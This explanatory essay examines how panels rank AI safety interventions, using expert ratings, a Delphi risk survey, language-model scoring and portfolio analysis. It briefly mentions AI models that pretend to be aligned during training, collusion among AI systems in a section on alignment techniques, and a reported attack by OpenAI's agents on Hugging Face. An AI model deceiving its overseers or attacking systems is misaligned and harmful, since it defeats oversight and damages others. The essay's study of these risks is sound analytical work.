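| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted value | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The values reflect the wording of the guide participants used, which is a good argument for them. If the guide describes a 5 as vastly more important than a 4, treating them as close would misrepresent what the raters meant. But the conversion makes the number of 5s matter more than anything else. Ten ratings of 4 average 4.0 and convert to 10. Three 5s and seven 3s average only 3.6 but convert to (300 + 7) ÷ 10 = 30.7, so the conversion reverses their ranking.

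The conversion would be badly wrong for the six invented candidates. B has a reach of 5 and D a reach of 4, so B's converted value would be ten times D's, although their shares of risk are 7% and 6%. Converting all three criteria and adding them would give E 111 points, B and C 101 each, and F 90. A and D, the two balanced candidates, would finish last with 21 each because neither has a 5.

The negative value also means that the formula would rank a harmful project higher for being more expensive. A project with an average importance of −10 would have a cost-effectiveness of −5 if its denominator was 2 and −1 if it was 10. None of the published areas has a negative score, so this did not affect the final list.

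### What one rating of 5 can do

The paper gives the converted average and the standard deviation for each of the 20 leading areas, but not the individual ratings. Because there were so few raters and only five possible values, readers can often work out the individual ratings from these numbers.

An AI security resource hub, much like candidate C, ranked first for cost-effectiveness at 2.29, with an importance of 8.75. Its figures fit one set of twelve ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Ten of the twelve people therefore rated it 3 or lower. If the 5 had been a 4, its importance would have dropped to 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33, putting it outside the top ten.

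The conversion also decided which area ranked first for importance. A national deterrence strategy, meaning a policy for discouraging other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI, came first at 46.89. Its figures are consistent with nine ratings (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2), which have an ordinary average of 4.0. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights and data during processing, came fourth at 42.73. It appears to have had four 5s and seven 4s, an ordinary average of 4.36. Those ratings match the converted figures exactly but imply a standard deviation of 0.50 on the original scale, where the paper prints 0.52. On ordinary averages, confidential computing would have scored well above the deterrence strategy. The converted scale puts the strategy ahead because 5s made up a slightly larger share of its ratings.

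Neither order is obviously right. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings, but a field looking for a few outstanding projects might want that. Publishing both rankings would have let readers see how much the results depended on the choice.

### Two lists with one area in common

The researchers' lists of the ten most important areas and the ten most cost-effective areas have very little in common, as a selection from them shows. The last column shows importance divided by cost-effectiveness, which equals effort × (existing efforts + 1).

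| Area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 | about 1,200 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
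| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 3.8 |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) attributes the difference to the nature of the work, since the cost-effective areas are mostly basic shared tools, while the most important ones tend to need large institutions or deep technical research. That is plausible, but the ratio would rank cheap projects higher whatever their nature. Among the 20 published areas, the highest importance is about five times the lowest, while the highest cost-effectiveness is more than 100 times the lowest. The eleven most cost-effective areas have denominators of about 60 or less, and the other nine are above 200. As with the six invented candidates, the ranking depends mostly on the denominator.

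The paper's appendix lists two areas as being in both top tens, the auditing protocols and the risk management framework for agents. Only the auditing protocols belong in both, because the table of scores ranks the framework eleventh for importance. The same ranking appears a few lines later in the appendix. The published total of 18 areas confirms this. Two lists of ten with one area in common contain 19 areas. The researchers merged three areas about sharing information into one, which left 17, then added the area ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness to reach 18. With two areas in common, the same steps would have given 17.

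The mistake did not change the final selection. A more important problem is that the published table of the ten most cost-effective areas leaves out the auditing protocols, which rank second for cost-effectiveness, because they already appear in the table for importance. A funder who read only the cost-effectiveness table would miss the one area that did well on both measures.

The influence of the number of existing projects is also unclear. According to the appendix, it mattered least of the three factors. Yet the denominator for confidential computing is roughly 560 times the one for the resource hub, and either effort or the number of existing projects must account for most of that difference. Rounding makes that ratio uncertain, because a cost-effectiveness printed as 0.02 could mean a denominator from about 1,700 to 2,850.

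The appendix mentions a rubric for rating effort but does not include it. If effort ran from 1 to 5, it could account for a factor of five at most, and the counts would have to account for a factor of more than 100. There would then have to be over 400 existing efforts on confidential computing, even if it had the highest effort rating. Two researchers are unlikely to have found that many serious projects on one topic, so the effort scale was probably much wider, perhaps with a conversion like the one for importance. If so, the claim about the counts may be correct. Publishing the rubric and the counts would settle the question.

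### Who ran the exercise

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, assessment and auditing to AI laboratories and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses these ties and states that its recommendations could expand both companies' markets.

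The auditing protocols and the specifications for security testing, which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness, are both close to what Irregular sells. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

Several features of the exercise limited the influence of the authors' interests. Workshop participants rated importance, a separate group rated effort, and the facilitators of the effort interviews could explain the criteria but not offer opinions on the projects. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour those interests. A company's view of the field could still shape the initial list or the rules for counting existing efforts. A result that depended heavily on either would deserve more suspicion than one that depended on the importance ratings.

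A reader who distrusts the authors can still use the ranking by checking whether a recommendation holds without their contribution. The auditing protocols' place on the importance list depends only on the workshop's ratings and the conversion. The testing specifications' high rank also depends on effort and the number of existing efforts, so such a reader has more reason to doubt it.

### Which candidates survive a change of rule

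Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs within reasonable limits and seeing whether the answer changes. The Government Analysis Function recommends first changing one input at a time, to find out which matter most, and then trying combinations.

The British guide to options appraisal has an example with four options. The original weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% put Option A ahead of Option C by 85 points to 78.5. Changing them to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, one table gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion, and the next table gives it 80. With a score of 40, C would have 75 points under the new weights and A would stay first. A panel should test both scores and weights, because one doubtful score matters more here than the change in weights.

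For the six invented candidates, suppose panel members agree that each weight should be between 1 and 3 but can't agree on exact numbers. They can still choose the top four without them. Incident reporting (A), audits (D) and the test suite (E) finish in the top four under every combination of weights in that range, although E ties with F for fourth place in the most extreme case. The remaining place goes to the hardware (B) if reach has more weight than feasibility, and to the resource hub (C) if it has less. The totals for B and C differ by three times the difference between those two weights. The weight on measurability doesn't affect this gap because both candidates score 3 on it.

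A panel with room for four candidates therefore only has to decide whether it values reach more than feasibility. A panel with room for one has a much harder choice, because E ranks first on the plain sum, B when reach counts triple, and C on the ratio of benefit to cost.

Other rules tell a similar story:

- The threshold of 3 keeps A, D and E, and the product ranks them as the top three.
- The ratio puts all three in the top four, behind or alongside C.
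- A lexical order that starts with reach puts A and D in the top four but drops E to fifth.

A and D are the most robust candidates, though neither comes first outright under any rule in the table. A can't come first outright with any set of positive weights, so a panel that looked only at winners would never choose it. A beats E only if the weight on reach exceeds the other two weights combined, and in that case B beats A.

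No rule that rewards higher ratings can put F ahead of B, because B equals F on reach and beats it on the other two criteria. A panel might reasonably drop F for that reason, although the Government Analysis Function advises considering cost before dropping such options. F costs $20 million and B costs $50 million, so F has the better ratio, at 0.4 to 0.14. But if F has a 5% chance of success and B a 20% chance, adjusting for those chances reduces the ratios to 0.02 for F and 0.028 for B, so B has the better ratio.

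The auditing protocols, the one area in both top tens of *AI Security Priorities*, do worse under the same test. Their published figures fit an ordinary average of about 3.83 out of 5. At least twelve other areas had higher averages, so without the conversion the protocols would have ranked thirteenth or lower for importance. Their place on both lists therefore depends on accepting that a 5 is worth ten 4s. They would still be a good choice for a funder who cares about cost-effectiveness, since ordinary averages would still put them well ahead of confidential computing on that measure.

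Some rules are too unreasonable to include in such a test. For example, converting every criterion to the scale from −10 to 100 would drop A and D from the shortlist, but nobody has argued that a feasibility of 5 is ten times as good as a 4. If candidates had to pass under every conceivable rule, none would be left. The panel should decide which rules are defensible before it sees the totals, for the same reason that it fixes its criteria before reading the proposals.

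## Errors in the ratings and what they do to the short list

Every rule for combining ratings takes the ratings as given, but a 4 for reach is usually one person's judgement after a few minutes, or the average of a few such judgements, and the candidate may deserve a 3. Averaging more raters' opinions shrinks the errors that vary from rater to rater, but not the errors that most raters share.

### Where the errors come from

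Suppose each rater typically misses the true value by one point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An average of four raters then typically misses by half a point, and an average of sixteen by a quarter. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many raters, and specialists are scarce. The top-ranked area in the IAPS survey had three ratings for importance.

This arithmetic also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. People who read the same papers and attend the same conferences tend to overlook the same things. If r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, the typical error of an average of n raters is:

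typical error = one rater's error × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, sixteen raters still miss by 0.59 points, and a thousand would miss by 0.55. The usual remedy for shared errors is to recruit people with different training, employers and nationalities, but newcomers to the subject may make larger errors. A panel also can't easily check whether it has recruited widely enough, because shared errors don't show up as disagreement.

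Raters may also favour their own field. They probably chose it because they thought it mattered, and a high rating could bring it money. A panel can compare specialists' ratings with everyone else's, but it can't tell from a gap which group is wrong, since outsiders may be relying on a topic's reputation.

Commercial interest is a similar problem, except that the rater's employer gains. The standard remedy is disclosure, as in the AI security exercise, but readers still have to guess how much the interest affected a rating. Excluding everyone with an interest is safer but loses a lot of practical knowledge.

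Vague scales cause errors even among careful raters. If one person's 4 means "helps a lot" and another's means "prevents most of the harm", their average means very little. Written descriptions of each point on the scale help if they are comparable across very different candidates, but that is hard to achieve. Ratings based on outdated knowledge are harder to notice, because a rating looks the same a year after someone entered it. Regular rechecks help but take more of the experts' time.

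### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

The Delphi method is meant to remove several of these errors. Researchers ask experts the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity discourages experts from deferring to a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

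*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

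The 24 risks came from an earlier synthesis of 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

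These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems to release | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
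| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts expected mitigation to reduce the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but they had to imagine the mitigations themselves. The researchers kept their description of mitigation short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They concede that different experts may have pictured different policies.

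The experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk, and how responsible each was for addressing it. Consensus here meant that at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median, though a supplement to the study gives the second figure as 50%. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

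Part of this contrast comes from the consensus rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the raters gave a 5, so these pairings are already close to meeting the second condition, whereas a median of 3 can arise with only a third of the raters on 3. The first condition is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only 4s and 5s are within a point of it. The experts probably did agree more about the extreme cases, but the two percentages exaggerate or understate this by an unknown amount. The researchers set no consensus rule for severity, where experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

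Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organizations) both had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI had medians of 2 to 3, although they were among the most vulnerable. The responsibility rating combined three things: obligation to act, ability to act, and contribution to the harm. A screening body would want separate ratings for each, because a developer that ought to act may still be unable or unwilling to.

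The Delphi rounds could not remove every source of error. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form, and they may be more worried about AI risks than their peers. Different groups also rated different risks, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. Environmental harm, which ended among the five highest-rated risks with mitigations, had the fewest raters.

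A separate question provides a small check on experts' bias toward their own fields. All 272 experts saw the full list and picked the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, but the people who claimed expertise in it had ranked it twentieth for severity. These specialists seem to have been less concerned about it than the full group, although severity and worry are different questions.

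The scale also left out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After testing it on six experts, the researchers raised the lower limit for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit for severe losses at $10 billion. The anonymity that protects junior experts from senior ones also hides participants' interests. Nine participants worked for frontier AI companies, and readers can't tell how their ratings changed the combined results.

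Between rounds, a language model summarized the experts' comments for the group. The experts could also read the comments themselves, but a slanted summary would have pushed everyone in the same direction. Some experts might also rate the risks from groups of interacting AI systems higher now, because the last round closed eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The ratings support the claim that many different risks are serious more strongly than they support the exact percentages or any particular order. The researchers point out that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Even the first and last rows of the table have overlapping 95% intervals around their averages, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

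### Why a ranking of risks is not a ranking of interventions

The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones to adopt, or how tractable each risk is. Suppose one risk accounts for 20% of all expected harm, and the best candidate against it would remove 2% of that, or 0.4% of the total. Another risk accounts for 5%, and a candidate against it would remove 30% of that, or 1.5% of the total. A funder who worked down the list from the largest risk would fund the first candidate before the second, even though the second would remove more harm.

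The difference between the two scenarios does not reliably show how tractable each risk is. The chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, and the chance from concentration of power by about two fifths. The researchers give three possible reasons for the larger falls: experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, safeguards may already have been on the way, or the risks may have had further to fall because they started higher. The study cannot separate these explanations or attribute any of the falls to a particular measure.

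Some of the 24 risks also contribute to others. Competition between developers does much of its damage by making it more likely that somebody releases a dangerous system, so a measure that eased competition would reduce several risks at once. No single entry in a list of risks covers that benefit, or a broad candidate such as incident reporting (A).

The severity averages can also mislead. Each level of the scale covers monetary losses about a hundred times larger than the level below, and the jump to catastrophic is larger still. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, so its average is 4, and another has an even chance of minor harm (2) or catastrophe (5), so its average is 3.5. If a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as severe harm, the second risk has about fifty times the expected harm of the first, yet it ranks lower. In the published results, false information is only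 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities on average severity, but its chance of catastrophe is 40% lower. A body that wants to estimate reach should start from the full distributions, which the researchers have published with the rest of their data.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, says that "Experts point to three implications", which are stronger controls, enforceable rules for developers, and international coordination. The experts rated none of these. The researchers derive them from the size of the risks and from the economic argument that a company bears the cost of its caution while everyone else shares the benefit. A panel should not enter the three proposals in its spreadsheet as if 272 people had endorsed them, even though the argument may be right. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study of mitigations, covering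 effectiveness and tractability.

### Language models as raters

A language model can read 200 proposals overnight for a few dollars, so many analysts already use one to score policy texts. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores depend on the model. They also built an alternative that scores a policy from 0 to 100 on its emphasis on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition (antitrust), and industrial policy.

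Each goal has a rubric of six or seven weighted items, 31 in all. For safety and security, testing and evaluation counts for 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15% each, and whistleblower protection, third-party audits and physical safety for 10% each. The researchers interviewed 24 specialists, who found the weights too abstract to give numerical feedback on, so the researchers set them by combining the specialists' comments, the prominence of each topic in 91 model policies, and their own judgement.

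The instrument cuts a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage and each rubric line into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and calculates how close each passage is to each line. Each rubric line gets the score of its closest passage. Carvão and colleagues call this a "rubric-calibrated model", although they did not train it on anyone's ratings.

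They then gave the same rubrics to six commercial models and compared the results on five policies, one for each goal. The scores for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, show the pattern:

| Rater | Antitrust | Civil and human rights | Safety and security | National security | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-calibrated model | 50 | 46 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79 | 29 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
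| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 54 | 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 45 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models "flatten" policies, meaning they put most of the score on the headline theme and lose the differences among secondary ones, such as the law's provisions on access to data. In the ordinary sense, the calibrated scores are flatter, since they span 11 points and Gemini's span more than 97.

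The comparison doesn't show which set of scores is more accurate, because it includes no scores by human readers, and Carvão and colleagues do not claim that their model is superior. In their results, the calibrated model gives the Sherman Act, an American competition law from 1890, 41 for antitrust, 41 for national security and 37 for safety and security. A score of around 40 may therefore mean little more than that the text is a law. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can squeeze scores into a narrow range.

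The paper's appendix also gives two bills and a rule on exporting model weights identical scores on all six lines of the national security rubric, yet their totals are 53, 47 and 44. Weighting those six scores as the paper specifies gives 43.6, which rounds to the export rule's total, so the rows for the two bills are probably copies of the export rule's row. The code is public, and anyone who plans to rely on the scores should rerun it.

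More fundamentally, the tool measures emphasis, not effectiveness. It does not distinguish between provisions that require something, restrict it or grant an exemption, so a bill that banned third-party audits could score as high for audits as one that required them. Several of the specialists warned that a policy's effect depends on funding and enforcement, which may not be clear from the text. And because the score depends only on the closest passage, a proposer could raise it by adding one well-worded paragraph.

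The commercial models look useful for sorting, because on all five policies every model picked the same main goal as the calibrated one. They agreed much less on scores. For California's SB 53, an AI safety law, their safety scores ranged from 50 to 79. Carvão and colleagues used one prompt, chosen to resemble what a busy analyst would write, and did not test how much the scores change with the wording.

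A screening body could therefore let a model group candidates by subject, look for duplicates and flag entries that name no actor. Before using a model to rate reach or feasibility, the body should have several people rate perhaps thirty candidates and compare their ratings with the model's. Asking six models instead of one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The models learned from much the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and the formula for averaging raters applies to them too.

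### Why the top candidate usually disappoints

Even an unbiased panel will tend to overrate the candidate it ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A candidate reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because the raters happened to err in its favour, and the panel can't tell from the rating how much each contributed.

EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example with three options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimate has an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 (about two thirds of errors would be smaller than this, in either direction). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

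Suppose a long list has 100 candidates. Their true values and their rating errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top rating is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above average.
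3. True differences account for half of the variance in the ratings, so on average they account for half of any candidate's lead. The top-rated candidate is truly about 1.8 above average.

The panel has still done well, since a candidate picked at random would average zero. But the winner is only half as far above average as it looks, and it is usually not the best on the list, which would be about 2.5 above average. The damage depends on how large the errors are compared with the true differences:

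| Standard deviation of errors (true values: 1) | Top candidate appears | Top candidate truly is | Share of the lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 20% |

Among the winners in the table, the one in the last row has the highest rating and the lowest true value. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007 because of a simulation error, but the corrected figures still show the disappointment shrinking as the true values lie further apart. The disappointment grows as the list gets longer. With equal spreads, its expected size is about 1.1 for ten candidates, 1.8 for a hundred and 2.3 for a thousand.

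The remedy is to pull each rating towards the average, by more when the rating is less reliable. Smith and Winkler describe such corrections as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version:

corrected rating = average + k × (rating − average)

k = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If all the candidates' ratings are equally reliable, k is the same for each candidate and the correction does not change their order. The correction still matters when the panel compares the winner with a fixed standard, such as the smallest risk reduction that would justify spending $10 million. When reliability varies, the correction can also change the order. Suppose the average rating is 3, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1.

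| Candidate | Raters | Average rating | k | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4.6 | 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.33) = 0.43 | 3.7 |
| Y | 12 | 4.2 | 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.08) = 0.75 | 3.9 |

Y overtakes X because twelve people are harder to fool than three. Without the correction, small samples would crowd both ends of a ranking.

A panel never sees the true values, but it can estimate k. If different raters' scores for the same candidate typically have a variance of 1, an average of three has an error variance of 0.33. If those averages have a variance of 0.58 across the whole list, about 0.25 of that must come from real differences between candidates. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is a more thorough way to learn from the whole set how far to correct each member. Smith and Winkler used it, and the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions that its author also did in a paper published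 a year after theirs, which has had three citations in twenty years.

Disagreement between raters captures only the errors that differ, not shared blind spots, so a panel whose members all make the same mistake will calculate a k that is too high and correct too little. The average should come from similar candidates. A strong technical proposal on a list of mostly weak policy ideas should move towards the average for technical proposals, if there are enough of them to calculate one. Rankings by a ratio, such as benefit per dollar, need extra care, since a candidate can come first mainly because somebody underestimated its cost.

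### Good candidates that the first pass removes

Rating errors also push good candidates down the list. These errors are harder to discover than those that push weak candidates up, because only finalists get a full study.

The approximate chances below, from the same model, estimate how often it happens. They assume the same 100 candidates, with errors as large as the true differences, half an hour for each reading and 40 hours for each full study.

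| First pass | Chance that the best candidate makes the short list | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, ten places | 75% | 450 |
| One reader, twenty places | 89% | 850 |
| Two independent readers, ten places | 88% | 500 |
| One reader, eight places by rating and two at random | 70% | 450 |

With one reader and ten places, the panel leaves the best candidate off the short list about one time in four. Doubling the length of the list cuts these misses by more than half but takes another 400 hours. Adding a second reader takes only 50 hours and cuts them by nearly as much, because averaging two ratings halves the variance of the errors. The gain is smaller if the readers tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the panel still misses the best candidate about 19% of the time.

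The second reader only needs to read the top thirty candidates, which include the best one about 95% of the time. This would take 15 hours and catch most of what a single reader misses. Those thirty should still include the top ten, because otherwise the panel would be comparing single ratings that may be high by chance with averages of two.

Random places look unfavourable in the table because each of the 92 candidates outside the top eight has only about a 2% chance of being drawn, which doesn't make up for the two places lost. They are still useful because a body like Charity Entrepreneurship could study a few random rejects each year and slowly learn how many good ideas it drops early. If ten random rejects all turned out to be weak, about a quarter of all rejects could still be good, at the usual 95% confidence level. Random places are also one of the few defences against a blind spot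 that every available reader shares.

Rating errors matter much more if a few candidates account for most of the possible risk reduction. Suppose the 100 candidates would together remove 100 units of risk. If they are all about equally good, the best might remove 1.5 units, and leaving it off the short list would lose less than one unit, since another decent candidate would take its place. If the best would instead remove 50 units, a one in four chance of leaving it off means losing 12.5 units on average. Spending 50 hours on reading to raise its chance of making the list from 75% to 88% would then gain about 6.5 units on average, more than six average candidates would remove together.

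Nobody has measured how the value of AI safety interventions is distributed. The Delphi study gives little sign that a few risks are much larger than the rest, since the estimated chances of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations all lie between 5% and 12%. But averaging many people's guesses tends to narrow the range of results, and interventions can differ enormously even when risks do not, because some interventions fail completely.

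Concentrated value also complicates the correction for the optimizer's curse. The simple formula assumes that exceptional candidates are as rare as the bell curve implies. If they are more common, a very high rating is more likely to be right, and halving its lead would hide the candidate the panel is looking for. But errors can be extreme too, as with Charity Entrepreneurship's early estimate of 723,000,000 for a single idea. A formula cannot distinguish an exceptional candidate from an extreme error using the rating alone. Another half-hour with the proposal is often enough to settle the question, so a panel should reread any candidate with an extraordinary rating before correcting or accepting it.

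## Choosing a set of interventions instead of the best single ones

A panel cannot work out which candidates to choose together from ratings alone, even perfectly accurate ones, because each rating describes only one candidate. Suppose a regulator can afford two of three measures against a type of incident that happens 100 times a year. Measure A would stop 60 incidents. Measure B would stop 50, all of them among the 60 that A stops. Measure C would stop 30, all of which A would miss. A and B together would therefore stop 60 incidents, while A and C would stop 90.

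| Measures adopted | Incidents stopped |
|---|---|
| A alone | 60 |
| B alone | 50 |
| C alone | 30 |
| A and B | 60 |
| B and C | 80 |
| A and C | 90 |

A regulator who ranked the measures individually would adopt A and B, the worst of the three pairs. B adds nothing once A is in place, while C adds its full 30. Even B and C, the two weakest measures on their own, would stop more incidents together than A and B.

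*Bounds in Tree-Based Approaches to Generate Project Portfolios* notes that such relations are irrelevant as long as a decision-maker can pick only one option. They start to matter with the second pick, and they take several forms:

- Overlap: two candidates stop the same harm, as A and B do.
- Dependence: one candidate needs another, as audits may need secure infrastructure for outside testers.
- Conflict: one candidate blocks or weakens another. A ban on AI-written news would leave publishers with nothing to label, and two projects may compete for the same few specialists.
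- Shared failure: the same condition defeats both candidates, so the second gives no protection when the first fails.

### Safeguards that fail together

Shared failure matters most when a laboratory combines safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions, which is no better than having one safeguard.

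Safeguards that share some of their failures are nearly as bad as safeguards that share all of them. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, with half of each one's failures caused by one common weakness and the rest independent. All ten then fail together about 5% of the time, so adding nine safeguards to the first only halves the risk.

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as models that pretend to be aligned during training. The techniques closest to current practice, including training on ratings from people or from another AI, shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, however, largely cover each other's weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such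 as honesty. Dung and Mai list debate as vulnerable to five of the seven conditions and representation engineering to two, but the only condition that defeats both is a model that generalizes from its training in dangerous ways.

A panel that counted each technique's weaknesses separately would miss how well techniques complement each other. Training on human ratings also has five marked weaknesses, but it adds no protection to representation engineering because it fails in both conditions where representation engineering fails. Debate does add protection against early deception.

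However, it isn't enough for techniques to fill each other's gaps on paper. By the same table, representation engineering and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without acting in it, would together cover all seven conditions. But one condition is that developers may refuse to accept weaker performance for the sake of safety, and adding a technique that barely reduces performance doesn't undo the loss from one that reduces it a lot. Techniques may also be incompatible. Dung and Mai warn that nobody has shown how to fit debate into the usual way of training large models.

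The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and one row of its table, on iterated amplification, is doubtful. In this technique, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The table marks it as safe from deception and collusion, but the text describes it as prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among those with the fewest. A panel can still easily borrow the method by listing the conditions that would defeat each finalist and looking for ones that recur.

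### Two billion possible policy packages

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) scored sets of policies instead of single ones. They studied three harms from generative AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) collected policies from members of the public, who read short stories about AI harms in the United States, set five years ahead, and wrote down who should do what to prevent them. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that were not policies, such as family interventions for people addicted to AI content, which left 228 actions against ten harms. A second group of participants rated their agreement with each action from 1 to 7 and its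 priority from 1 to 3.

The later study merged more of the similar actions and kept 31 for political manipulation. Each can be in or out of a package, so there are 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible packages. The score for a package is:

score = (α × harm reduction) − (β × cost) + (γ × public support)

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The three components work as follows:

- Harm reduction: a language model rewrites three stories as if the actions had become law. It then rates the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning how many people the harm affects. The fall in severity counts for 65% and the fall in magnitude for 35%.
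- Cost: the authors rated each action from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or major change). If any one of them thought it legally or technically infeasible, it became "nonviable". The package's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.
- Public support: each action's average agreement multiplied by its average priority. The package gets the average of these products, not the sum.

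The researchers rescaled the components so that differences in units would not decide the result. Scoring every package would have taken far too long, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. For political manipulation it worked like this:

1. Create about 200 random packages and score them.
2. Pick two packages as parents, giving better scores a better chance.
3. Four times out of five, swap a stretch of the parents' lists to make two new packages. Otherwise copy the parents.
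4. Give every action in the two packages a 3% chance of switching in or out.
5. Repeat until there is a full new generation, which also includes the three best old packages unchanged.
6. Score the new generation and start again from step 2, stopping when further generations bring no improvement.

This kind of search can settle on a good package and miss the best one. Two thirds of the packages it produced were unique, and repeated runs with the same weights often gave different packages with similar scores. The weights themselves made a large difference, as these averages over the three harms show:

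| Weights on harm, cost and support | Number of actions, average (range) | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm only | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 | 1.63 |
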